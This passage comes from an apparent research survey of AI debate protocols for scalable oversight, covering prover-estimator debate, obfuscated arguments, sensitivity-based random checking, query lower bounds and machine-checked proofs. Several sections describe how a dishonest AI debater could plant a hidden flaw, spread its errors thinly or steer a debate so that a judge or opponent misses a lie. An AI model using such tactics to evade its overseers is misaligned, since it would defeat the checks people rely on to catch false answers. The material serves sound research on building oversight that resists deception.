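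To keep a liar's payoff near zero, Bob doesn't need the correct answers. His errors only have to be ones that Alice cannot exploit. Let g(x) be the correct answers to the subclaims for question x, and h(x) Bob's probabilities for the possible answers. The proof calls h indistinguishable from g if every test f in a set F satisfies

| E[ f(x, z, h(x)) : z = g(x) ] − E[ f(x, z, h(x)) : z drawn from h(x) ] | < δ,

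where E is the average over questions and random draws. A test looks at the question, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The set F contains every test that Alice could compute with a few calls to her own strategy.

Her payoff in the last round is one of these tests, so its average is almost the same whether the answer is the correct one or is drawn at random using Bob's probabilities. With a random draw, she would be betting at exactly fair odds, so her average gain would be zero. A similar comparison between successive rounds limits her gain from step 4. Her total gain over d rounds, apart from the opening payment, is at most about (2d + 1)δ, so the proof sets δ to η/(2d + 1).

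The probabilities come from online gradient descent, which starts by giving every combination of answers the same probability. If some test can tell these probabilities from the truth by at least δ, the procedure shifts them to reduce the difference, then looks for another such test. By a standard theorem, this takes at most about 4.5 × 2^q/δ² shifts. With δ = 0.1, that is 900 for a single yes-or-no claim (q = 1) and about 460,000 for ten subclaims (q = 10). Bob's circuit then only has to repeat the list of shifts for each question it gets.

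### Why the proof does not supply a refuter

Nobody can run this descent, because each shift depends on comparing the current probabilities with the correct answers, averaged over the questions, and the debaters cannot feasibly compute those answers. The proof shows that a suitable list of shifts exists and is short enough for Bob to use, but not how he would get it.

A program can exist and still be extremely hard to find. For example, a tiny program that prints a prime factor of RSA-2048 exists, since someone could write the digits into it, but nobody knows the digits. The estimator may be much easier to find through training, because it only needs to give good probabilities, but this is a hope that the theorem does not establish.

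*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* makes the same criticism of debate theory in general. In its model, the debaters have to learn from verdicts how the judge decides, and they may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists. The paper constructs cases where competing debaters cannot learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute, discussing Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, raised the possibility that the existence of small circuits for Bob is too weak a result to matter in practice.

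Training gives Bob some of the information he needs for the descent, because the judge's rulings show whether the subclaims that end each debate are true. But the rulings cover only a small sample of subclaims, and Alice chooses which ones.

### The mistake in the first preprint

In the first preprint, from June 2025, Bob estimated the subclaims one at a time. After each estimate, a random answer to that subclaim was drawn, and his later estimates could depend on the answers already drawn. When Alice picked a subclaim, the next round used the estimate Bob had given after those earlier draws. This let her profit from an obfuscated argument.

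In the earlier example, one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob honestly believes that exactly one is false, so if the first nine draws all come out true, which happens one time in ten, he must say that the tenth is certainly false. But the draws were random and revealed nothing about the real answers, so the tenth subclaim is still true nine times out of ten. Alice picks it, says "too low", and gains 0.9 on average. The other nine times in ten, one of the first nine draws comes out false, and Bob must say that the tenth is certainly true. Alice then says "too high" and gains 0.1 on average. Across all cases, she averages 0.18 at full stakes, when she should get nothing.

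The corrected version carries forward Bob's overall estimate of 90%, which doesn't depend on the draws. It also changed the definition of stability. The old definition limited Bob's error on each subclaim given the earlier answers, and required the conclusion's error to be smaller than the largest subclaim error. In an example from Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the first version, 90% confidence in each subclaim should produce 95% confidence in the claim.

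With overall estimates, no argument can guarantee that the conclusion's error is no larger than the largest error in the subclaims. Bob can say there is a 10% chance that all the subclaims are false together, which puts each subclaim and the conclusion at 90%. The corrected theorem therefore allows the conclusion's error to be up to ρ times the largest subclaim error, with ρ at least 1, and raises the stakes by the same factor to compensate. The factor in the size bound also rose from 2^(2q) to 2^(3q), which is about a thousand times larger for ten subclaims.

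### Who moves first

Bob's strategy in the theorem is tailored to Alice's, so the result describes a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best response to it. Game theorists call a stable outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium.

Suppose each condition for completeness holds on all but a fraction ε of questions, and η is ε/ρ^(d+1). If training ends close enough to this equilibrium that Alice could gain less than ε/ρ^(d+1) by switching strategies, she answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly. With ε = 1%, ρ = 2 and three rounds, fewer than 5% of her answers are wrong, but her possible gain from switching must be below about 0.0006, where the final stake is 1. With ten rounds, it must be below about 0.000005.

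Li and colleagues describe this guarantee as much weaker than that of a protocol in which each debater has one honest strategy that wins against every opposing strategy. Bob's best reply can depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, so they expect training to be less stable. One practical response is to update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she faces an opponent who has adapted to her. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests freezing Alice after training and continuing to train Bob, to test whether she held back from exploring some strategies during training. If her reward hardly falls, she probably did not hold back.

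The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In the two-round example above, a lying Alice who always says "too low" comes out ahead in 99 debates out of 100. The judge can't tell from one of these debates who was honest, and only Alice's average payoff shows that lying didn't help.

### Honest arguments that earn nothing

The protocol stops a liar from profiting, but it can also stop an honest prover from profiting if her argument is fragile. Suppose ρ is 2 and Alice defends a true claim for three rounds, each time breaking a claim into ten subclaims that must all be true. Bob lies and says the claim is certainly false. He can keep his estimates consistent while being off by 1/10, then 1/100, then 1/1,000. He then loses only 1/1,000 when the judge rules, whereas he would have lost the opening payment of 1/16 by telling the truth.

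Barnes made this objection in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving. Barnes praised the technical work but called the preprint's title a bit misleading, and wrote that the work should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes wrote that the original problem was always to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes therefore did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post, and noted that the stability condition excludes any proof that needs all of its steps to be correct.

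That comment was about the first version. The corrected version has no fixed cutoff, because designers can raise ρ to 10 and admit the fragile argument above. But η would then have to be below 1/10,000 instead of below 1/16, which would multiply the bound on Bob's circuit by about 390,000. Raising ρ that far would also remove the advantage over checking everything, since ρ would equal q.

Brown-Cohen and Irving answer that stability is "required for usefulness, but not for safety". If no stable argument exists, Alice still gains nothing by lying. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats this as a case where the protocol returns no answer, and acknowledges that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened on a large share of questions. Brown-Cohen and Irving's reply is sound but limited. They concede Barnes's main point, and Irving wrote that he agreed with Barnes's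 assessment. Pfau thought the result should still matter to people who had not realized that obfuscation could be confined to completeness.

No one knows how often stable arguments exist. In their summary, Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that, under the first version's definition, stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim. A judge would then have to decide whether the evidence was independent. Pfau proposed a test case in which debaters argue over whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem. The debaters can read the proof but the judge cannot, so the dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct. Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence in this case.

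Barnes would prefer a protocol that accepts a fragile argument when the debaters could quickly find a flaw if there were one. That would include a primality test, where the debaters understand the mathematics well enough to check any proposed lemma, but not the argument about intervals. Prover-estimator debate doesn't use this difference. It relies on how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, and in both arguments the conclusion depends on every step.

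### If the prover knows where the flaw is

Bob's estimates work against an Alice who, like him, doesn't know where the flaw is. A reader posting as Gurkenglas asked what happens when Alice knows and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory, both debaters have the same heuristics, modeled as a shared set of functions that either can call. In practice, they would be copies of one model or similar models, and Bob might read Alice's context or her internal reasoning. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

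This assumption matters most for a debater who plants a flaw. Suppose Alice draws a random secret during the debate and uses it to hide one false subclaim among ten. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice then picks a true one and says "too low", which gains her 1/10 every time and never risks the false one. The theorem doesn't cover her because it treats her strategy as a fixed function that Bob's circuit can consult, and Bob would need the secret to consult hers.

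The judge can also be a weak point. Charlie Steiner, another reader, asked about people who consistently rate unpleasant claims as improbable. Their judgements would conflict, so Alice could catch Bob either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself. Irving answered that a systematic bias would corrupt the result even if people judged every step of the full argument, so we cannot expect a debate that only shortens the checking to remove it.

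### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play both roles. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

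Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Each iteration updated the estimator to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's answers. Every fifth iteration also updated the prover, using reinforcement learning on its debate rewards. This schedule followed the advice to let the estimator adapt faster, but it gave the prover at most 20 updates.

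Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behavior had moved from the original model remained almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Their rewards were near zero, and their estimates still fluctuated heavily. The largest version took four days and 200 gigabytes of GPU memory to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

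Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, because good incentives at equilibrium do not guarantee that ordinary training will reach that equilibrium. The proof does not close this gap either, and their set-up favored the method in one way, since it labeled the subclaims with the judge's answers, as the theorem's descent requires. But their results fit a simpler explanation at least as well. The prover could not write relevant subclaims, so it was not playing the game that the theorem describes. The model also hardly changed in 20 updates, so the results are weak evidence of where longer training would lead.

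The experiment did not test resistance to obfuscation either. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computation, planted no hidden flaws, and did not measure whether the prover was obfuscating. They propose training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, restricting subclaims to a few fixed types, and only then trying deep arguments with hidden errors.

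## How does an argument's sensitivity to error set the cost of checking it?

In prover-estimator debate, the stability ρ determines whether an honest Alice can gain from an argument. It also determines how many random checks it takes to expose a false argument. Li and colleagues proved this in October 2026, using the fact that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs to find an answer.

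### The liar's problem and the checker's problem

Suppose Alice supports a claim with q subclaims and gives a yes-or-no answer to each. An agreed rule turns these answers into an answer to the claim. A sensitive block is any set of subclaims whose answers would change the conclusion if someone reversed all of them at once. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to the following problem, in which each sensitive block B has a weight w_B:

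maximize Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B,

subject to w_B ≥ 0 and, for every subclaim i, Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i.

A liar can use these weights to make the conclusion always wrong while each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. To do this, the liar picks one block B at random, with probability w_B/ρ, and gets exactly the subclaims in that block wrong.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual that approaches the same number from the other side. In this case, the dual gives each subclaim a weight tᵢ:

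minimize t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q,

subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block B, Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B.

A checker can use these weights to choose which subclaim to check. If it draws subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding an error, whichever sensitive block the errors occupy. By linear programming duality, both programs have the same optimum, ρ, so the liar can't spread the errors thinly enough to push that chance below 1/ρ, and the checker can't guarantee a higher one.

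*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) relates this quantity to two others that allow only weights of 0 or 1. With those weights, the maximum is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, and the minimum is the size of the smallest set of subclaims that would settle the conclusion if the judge checked them all. These two numbers can differ greatly, but they are equal when the weights can be fractions. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces the idea of a checker who picks questions at random to a 2008 definition by Scott Aaronson.

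### Three arguments with 99 subclaims

Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that most published papers on a topic support some statistical assumption. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. Suppose Alice makes this subclaim for 66 of 99 papers. Her conclusion fails only if at least 17 of the 66 subclaims are false, because the remaining 49 papers are one short of a majority. Giving each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 covers every sensitive block, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, and it approaches 4 as the number of papers grows. If Alice is lying about the majority, a random draw from her 66 papers finds a false subclaim at least 17/66 of the time, or about 26%. With weights of only 0 or 1, the two programs would give 3 and 50 for this argument.

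Now suppose Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption. One error would overturn the conclusion, so each paper needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. A random draw might have only a 2% chance of finding the error. If a claim needs all 99 subclaims to be true, ρ is 99 and the chance falls to about 1%.

When Alice says that k of the 99 papers agree, and k is at least 50, ρ is k/(k − 49), which is about 5.5 for 60 papers and 9 for 55. If Alice is lying, she can lower ρ by claiming a larger majority, but this makes her easier to catch. If she claims 90, at least 41 of those subclaims are false, so checking one of the 90 at random finds a false one at least 41/90 of the time, or about 46%.

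ρ depends on the answers as well as the rule. Suppose again that a claim needs all 99 subclaims to be true, but Alice now says it is false because subclaim 7 is false. Then ρ is 1, because the judge only has to check subclaim 7.

### Drawing subclaims at random

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are wrong or estimate how likely each one is to be wrong. Alice answers the question, and the debaters then repeat three steps for d rounds:

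1. Alice breaks the current claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into her answer to the claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her breakdown. If it is above a fixed limit ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim at random, using the weights from the dual program. It becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave to it.

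After the last round, a person judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches that judgement.

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. Correcting all her wrong answers to the subclaims would also correct the conclusion, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their dual weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, in which case Alice has to defend it in the next round. After d rounds, she loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

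With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a lie is caught in one debate in 4⁵, or 1,024. Running about 4,700 debates on the same question gives a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If every claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, final subclaims, about two million times the number of debates.

| Argument at every step | Fewest errors that overturn it | ρ | Guaranteed chance of drawing an error | Five-round debates per catch, at most |
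|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 66 of 99 claimed true | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | About 880 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 claimed true | 1 | 50 | 2% | About 310 million |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | 1% | About 9.5 billion |

Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with one human judgement, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion final subclaims and Bob would have to check them. With random draws, Alice writes 495 subclaims per debate, or about 2.3 million over 4,700 debates.

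Adding rounds greatly increases the judge's work, because ten rounds at ρ = 4 take about a million debates for each lie Bob catches. Adding subclaims to a round increases it less, because a two-thirds majority has a ρ of about 4 however many subclaims there are. Alice could cover the same 9.5 billion final subclaims in two rounds of about 97,500 each. Bob would then catch a lie about once in 16 debates, but Alice would have to answer 195,000 subclaims in each debate.

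### Improvements on prover-estimator debate

Both protocols suit the same arguments, those with a low ρ at every step and subclaims that Alice can answer. An honest Alice with such an argument wins every debate under the new protocol.

The new protocol gives a stronger guarantee against a dishonest Alice, one that holds for each question and not just on average, so a rare but disastrous question gets the same protection as a routine one. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater has an honest strategy that works whatever the other does. Bob's weights depend only on the breakdown Alice has just given him, whereas an estimator's probabilities depend on her whole strategy.

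This matters most when Alice has planted a flaw and knows where it is. She can beat an estimator by steering the debate towards a true subclaim, but she can't influence a random draw. Even with that knowledge and unlimited computing power, she can't lower the chance of the flaw being caught below ρ⁻ᵈ.

However, Bob's calculation can be hard because the dual program has a condition for every sensitive block, and 99 subclaims form about 6 × 10²⁹ sets. For a majority vote, symmetry reduces the calculation to one division, but there may be no such shortcut for an irregular rule.

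Training may also be slow, because a lying Alice can win up to 1,023 of every 1,024 debates in the example, while an honest Alice wins all of them. The debaters would have to learn from the lying Alice's rare losses. Li and colleagues report no experiments.

### A lower limit on the number of questions

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. They consider a checker that reads Alice's whole argument, has an honest Bob's help and can exchange any number of messages with Alice. Its computation is unlimited, but it can consult human judgement only m times.

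Suppose an argument is d levels deep, every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and every final subclaim is a different question. Then some other set of human judgements would reverse the conclusion, but would change the chance that a checker asking m questions accepts it by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that gives the right verdict at least three quarters of the time must therefore ask at least ρᵈ/2 questions.

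The proof uses the liar's program. The checker asks about each final subclaim with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most m. Sensitivities multiply from one level to the next, so the whole argument has a sensitivity of at least ρᵈ. The liar can therefore pick a sensitive block at random so that each final subclaim has at most a 1/ρᵈ chance of being in it. On average, the checker asks about at most m/ρᵈ members of the block. If m is much smaller than ρᵈ, there is a block that the checker will probably miss entirely, in which case reversing the judgements in that block would change none of the answers it gets.

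This limit includes both Bob's predictions of human judgements and the questions the judge asks people. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge may ask only one person but Bob works through the entire argument.

An opponent who has learned from another source that the conclusion is false still has to find an error. If the dishonest debater has spread the errors as thinly as possible, an opponent who asks m questions finds one with a probability of at most m/ρᵈ. If all 99 subclaims must be true at each of five levels, for example, one wrong judgement among 9.5 billion makes the conclusion false. In the black-box model, the dishonest debater can therefore hide the flaw in a fragile argument without a one-way function or any other cryptography, and without knowing where the flaw is. Even a proof that P equals NP wouldn't help the opponent, because the limit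 is on the number of questions and not on computation.

But the limit applies only if asking is the only way to learn an answer. The number field sieve would take far fewer steps to factor RSA-2048 than asking about possible divisors one at a time, because it uses the arithmetic that determines which numbers are divisors. Human judgements also follow patterns, so an opponent may be able to predict many of them from a few.

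Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could exploit human judgement as fully as classical theorems exploit mathematical definitions, because this would require something like reading the code that implements human judgement. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would allow better protocols, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

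### Checking a single AI system

When the rule is simple, an ordinary program could play Bob's part in the random-draw protocol. Chen and colleagues ask whether oversight needs a second debater at all. They point out that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic.

They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. In their simplest protocol for such computations, the AI system (the prover) runs the computation and records every question and answer. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of this list, so it can't change the list later. It then gives a short proof that the list leads to the claimed result, assuming the listed answers are right. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random and asks a person those questions.

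With ε = 1%, checking takes 200 questions however long the computation is, and misses a false result at most about 13% of the time. The cryptography protects only against provers with limited computing power. Another version protects against provers with unlimited computing power, but the number of questions grows with the number of stages in which questions depend on earlier answers.

Li and colleagues show that ε-robustness keeps ρ at or below roughly 1/ε, even if the checker gives every question the same weight. Unequal weights can work much better. Suppose a conclusion requires a key premise to be true and a majority of 99 papers to agree, and Alice claims that the premise is true and that 66 of the papers agree. If only the premise is false, checking one of the 100 subclaims uniformly at random finds the error 1% of the time. The dual program gives the premise a weight of 1 and each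 of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 4.9. The checker then finds an error at least 20% of the time, whichever errors make the conclusion false.

A judge who faces a single prover cannot, in general, do without robustness. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for some t-step computations that consult a random function, the judge must query the function a number of times proportional to t, about as many as it would take to run the computation without help. This holds even if the judge exchanges more messages with the prover or assumes that the prover has limited computing power. Cryptography can show that the prover followed the rules, but not that the function gave the answers the prover reports.

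Structure in the black box can get around this limit. Chen and colleagues consider a black box O that computes a polynomial of fairly low degree. The prover encodes its questions as a polynomial G and the answers as a polynomial F, so that F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z if all the answers are right. Even one wrong answer makes the two sides different polynomials, which agree at relatively few points, so the judge can test the equation at one random point with a single question to O. With a million questions, a polynomial of degree 1,000 and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the test would miss a wrong answer with probability below 10⁻²⁹.

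A database can have this structure because there is a standard way to extend its entries to a polynomial. The method doesn't work for human judgement, since a random point would almost never correspond to a question anyone could put into words.

### Which real arguments are robust?

Arguments from accumulated evidence are the most promising. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies support a drug's efficacy. They expect ρ to be small in empirical science and law. For software, they compare a stable argument to good test coverage, where no single test shows that the code works but many together make it likely.

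Checking subclaims at random doesn't help with other arguments. When a computation is split in half, as in the 2018 protocol, both subclaims must be correct. ρ is therefore 2, and ρᵈ equals the number of final subclaims after d rounds of halving. A proof that needs every step is just as sensitive to error, but if it is formal, a computer may be able to check each step.

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require robustness, because people make mistakes and a result that changes when a few human answers change is not very meaningful. Li and colleagues likewise advise being suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence. This is sensible advice about what to believe, but some tasks are fragile by nature, such as Chen and colleagues' opening example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct.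 If one sentence in 10,000 is bad, 200 random checks have only a 2% chance of finding it. Doubly-efficient debate suits this task better, because Bob reads every sentence.

A low ρ also doesn't guarantee that the rule is sound. For example, most published papers on a question can support a false conclusion if journals rarely publish negative results. Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct answer to the claim, and a person has to be able to verify this for each breakdown. If people approve bad breakdowns, a dishonest debater can put the error in the rule, where checking a sample of subclaims won't reveal it.

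How many real oversight tasks are robust is still unknown, and Chen and colleagues list it as a question for experiments.

### Repeating judgements and taking a vote

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. For example, the judge could ask several people the same question, or ask it in several different ways, and take the majority answer. John von Neumann used majority voting in 1956 to design reliable machines from unreliable parts.

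The random-draw protocol's theorem assumes that human judgement is always right, so in practice the protocol needs a way to reduce human error. Suppose people are wrong 1% of the time. Over 4,700 five-round debates with ρ = 4, an honest Alice would lose about 47 through human error, while a lying Alice might lose only about 52. Chance typically shifts these totals by about seven, so the judge couldn't reliably tell the two apart. If five people judge each final subclaim and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 times. The honest Alice would then probably lose none, while the lying one would still lose about five.

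Voting does not make a fragile argument robust, though. Suppose a claim needs all 99 of its steps, and 11 pieces of evidence support each step by majority vote. Six false pieces under the same step are enough to overturn the conclusion. A random draw from the 1,089 pieces of evidence finds one of those six about once in 182 times. Without voting, a random draw would find a single false step once in 99 times. Voting forces a liar to get six pieces wrong instead of one, but it protects mainly against scattered errors, and a liar can put all six under one step. Lowering ρ requires evidence that bears directly on the conclusion instead of on separate steps.

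The early theorem that independent evidence makes stable arguments possible relied on such votes. It required each piece of evidence to be very likely to be right, regardless of what the other pieces indicated. The corrected version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper omits the theorem.

Majority voting helps only when people's errors are independent, because shared errors don't cancel out. If one question in 200 misleads everyone, the majority answer to it is wrong however many people vote. The honest Alice would then lose about 24 of the 4,700 debates, far more than the five extra losses that are supposed to expose a liar.

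Independence is also hard to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that asking the black box more questions cannot establish it, because the judge needs outside knowledge, such as how the evidence was produced. A judge who reads 15 papers one at a time may not notice that they all rely on the same faulty data set. If the judge can recognize the fault in any one of them, random draws work well, since all 15 subclaims are false. If the fault can't be seen in any single paper, the vote makes one mistake look like strong agreement, and Alice can choose sources to get this effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could argue about whether the evidence is independent, but they leave open how a judge would settle that debate.

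## Can long arguments in which every step matters be trusted?

Protocols that depend on robustness are of little use for most proofs and programs, because a single wrong step can overturn the conclusion and random checks will probably miss it. Honest arguments of this kind might still be trusted if the judge can find out whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one, or if a computer can check every step.

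### Would the opponent have found the flaw?

Barnes and Christiano describe a debate over whether RSA-2048 has prime factors. The honest debater runs a test that shows the number is composite, and defends the test by claiming that some lemma L is true and that L makes the test reliable. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and denies that any range contains one. Each then objects that one of the opponent's steps must be wrong, but says it can't tell which.

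The difference is how easily the complaining side could have found a mistake. A false lemma about prime numbers often has a counterexample that a debater can find. Suppose a debater defended a faulty primality test with the lemma that an odd number N is prime whenever dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. A computer that tries the odd numbers in order reaches a counterexample, 341 = 11 × 31, almost at once. This kind of search doesn't help with the claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below some X, because the claim is about a single number and smaller numbers can't be counterexamples to it.

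Barnes's hope for a protocol that accepts fragile but honest arguments depends on this difference. Debaters who understand number theory can judge a proposed lemma quickly, so they would know which branch of a bad primality proof to attack, but nothing they understand would help them find which range contains a factor.

A judge who knew how likely an opponent was to find a flaw would know how much to conclude from the opponent's failure to name one. Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If the opponent would find a flaw 95% of the time when one exists, and names none, the chance that the argument is flawed drops to about 5%. If the opponent would find a flaw only once in 10³⁰⁸ attempts, the chance stays at almost exactly 50%.

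It is hard for a debater to convince the judge that it would have spotted an error in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano note that the debater may know this only from having seen many similar cases, which gives the judge nothing to check. In other cases, the version of the argument that a person can follow is so far from the debater's own concepts that the debater couldn't find an error in it either.

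### Testing the debater on a problem with a known answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test that would replace arguing about findability. Bob makes a problem like the ones in Alice's argument, but plants a solution that only he knows. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice writes out her argument as a series of questions with her answers.
2. Bob either disputes one of those answers or presents his own problem.
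3. If he presents a problem, a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, has to answer it.
4. If the copy gives a definite answer, Bob may continue the debate from there. He knows the solution, so he can show the judge where a wrong answer fails.
5. If the copy answers "I don't know", Bob has to go back and dispute one of Alice's original answers.

In a small version of the factoring debate, Bob multiplies 89 by 97 and gives the copy 8,633. If the copy denies that there is a factor between 2 and 92, as Alice did for every range of RSA-2048, Bob names 89 and the judge checks it with one division. With primes of about 309 digits, Bob can still make the problem in seconds, but the copy has no feasible way to solve it.

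The test requires that Bob can make a problem together with its solution, and that Alice can't distinguish his problem from those that come up in real debates. If Bob chose his primes in an unusual way, for example, the copy might notice and correctly answer that it doesn't know.

Bitcoin's proof-of-work puzzles don't meet the first requirement. Solving one means finding a string w that gives an output of a rare form when hashed together with a given string x. Even if Bob can choose x, creating a puzzle whose answer he already knows takes him as long as solving one.

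A small change to the problem removes this obstacle. Suppose the problem gives both x and a random 70-bit target, and asks for a w that makes the hash begin with that target. Bob can pick x and w at random, compute one hash and use its first 70 bits as the target. Without w, nobody can feasibly tell this target from a random one. The essay suggests that this works because Bob is free to choose the output. Someone planting a clique or a satisfiable puzzle has the same freedom, since they choose which lines to add or which variables to negate.

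The essay also considers a rule that would always give Bob a supply of solved problems. It requires each problem to come up about as often as its reverse, whose solutions are exactly the candidates that fail the original check. Bob picks a problem and a candidate solution at random and runs the check. If the candidate passes, he presents the problem, and if it fails, he presents the reverse, so he has a solution either way.

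But the reverse of an easy problem can be very hard. Efficient algorithms can determine whether a road map has a route between two towns that uses at most k roads and visits no town twice. The reverse problem is to find a route that uses more than k roads and also visits no town twice, which is NP-hard. If k is high enough, the route must pass through every town on the map. An honest Alice who could answer every ordinary question would fail this test, so the essay rejects the rule.

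The longest-route example also makes it harder to answer the objection that the copy can always say "I don't know", leaving Bob to go back to guessing among Alice's original answers. If the rules penalized "I don't know" without any check that Bob's problems were about as hard as those in the debate, a dishonest Bob could defeat an honest Alice by giving her longest-route problems.

The researchers replied to the objection by saying that they had a different protocol with better properties, and prover-estimator debate followed a year later. It doesn't need Bob to construct any problems, but it rewards an honest prover very little for a fragile argument. So for fragile arguments, the trapdoor test remains an incomplete idea that works when problems have a convenient structure.

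### Requiring a proof that a machine can check

With a proof assistant such as Lean, the opponent no longer has to find the error, because Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the axioms. A debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors would have to supply a complete proof, and no such proof exists, however the debater divides up the ranges. Similarly, if a program has a hidden line that crashes it on one secret input, an opponent who can't find that input can ask for a formal proof that the program never crashes.

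This gives strong soundness but weakens completeness, because some claims that are almost certainly true may have no proof that anyone can feasibly find. One example is the claim that a random satisfiability puzzle with ten clauses per variable has no solution. The method also works only for proofs short enough to write out in full, and formal proofs are far longer than those mathematicians publish.

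Until recently, writing proofs that a computer can check took too much labor for most serious mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has about 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Generating it took around six billion output tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200,000 per intermediate theorem.

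Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a five-year, £1 million human project to formalize a more modern proof. In *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog of Xena, a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, he reports compiling and checking Anthropic's proof and wonders whether the company spent more than £1 million. Anthropic doesn't state the cost. But smaller theorems are clearly affordable, since its researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions.

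In October, the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, or nearly 2,900 lines for each page of the original proof.

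### A mistake that lasted 40 years

Most errors Axiom found in the published proof were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing assumptions. Another 34, about one for every 440 pages, were noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve.

The most serious gap concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that no simple group is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, one counterexample is the group PSL₂(49), which has only 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with two specialists in the field, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and proved a new theorem to fill the gap.

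The classification had an earlier gap. Mathematicians announced its completion in 1983, but one part was missing until a 1,221-page proof appeared in 2004. Expert readers sometimes find gaps much faster. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and about two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took Wiles about a year to repair.

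The repairs suggest that real proofs are less fragile than their logic implies. Formally, one false step leaves everything that depends on it unproved, but the classification survived all 34 departures because mathematicians or AI agents could find another way to prove the result each time. This is somewhat reassuring for a judge assessing a long proof by capable, honest people. It is much less reassuring in a debate, where a dishonest debater may start from a false conclusion, because any argument for a false conclusion has at least one error that nobody can repair.

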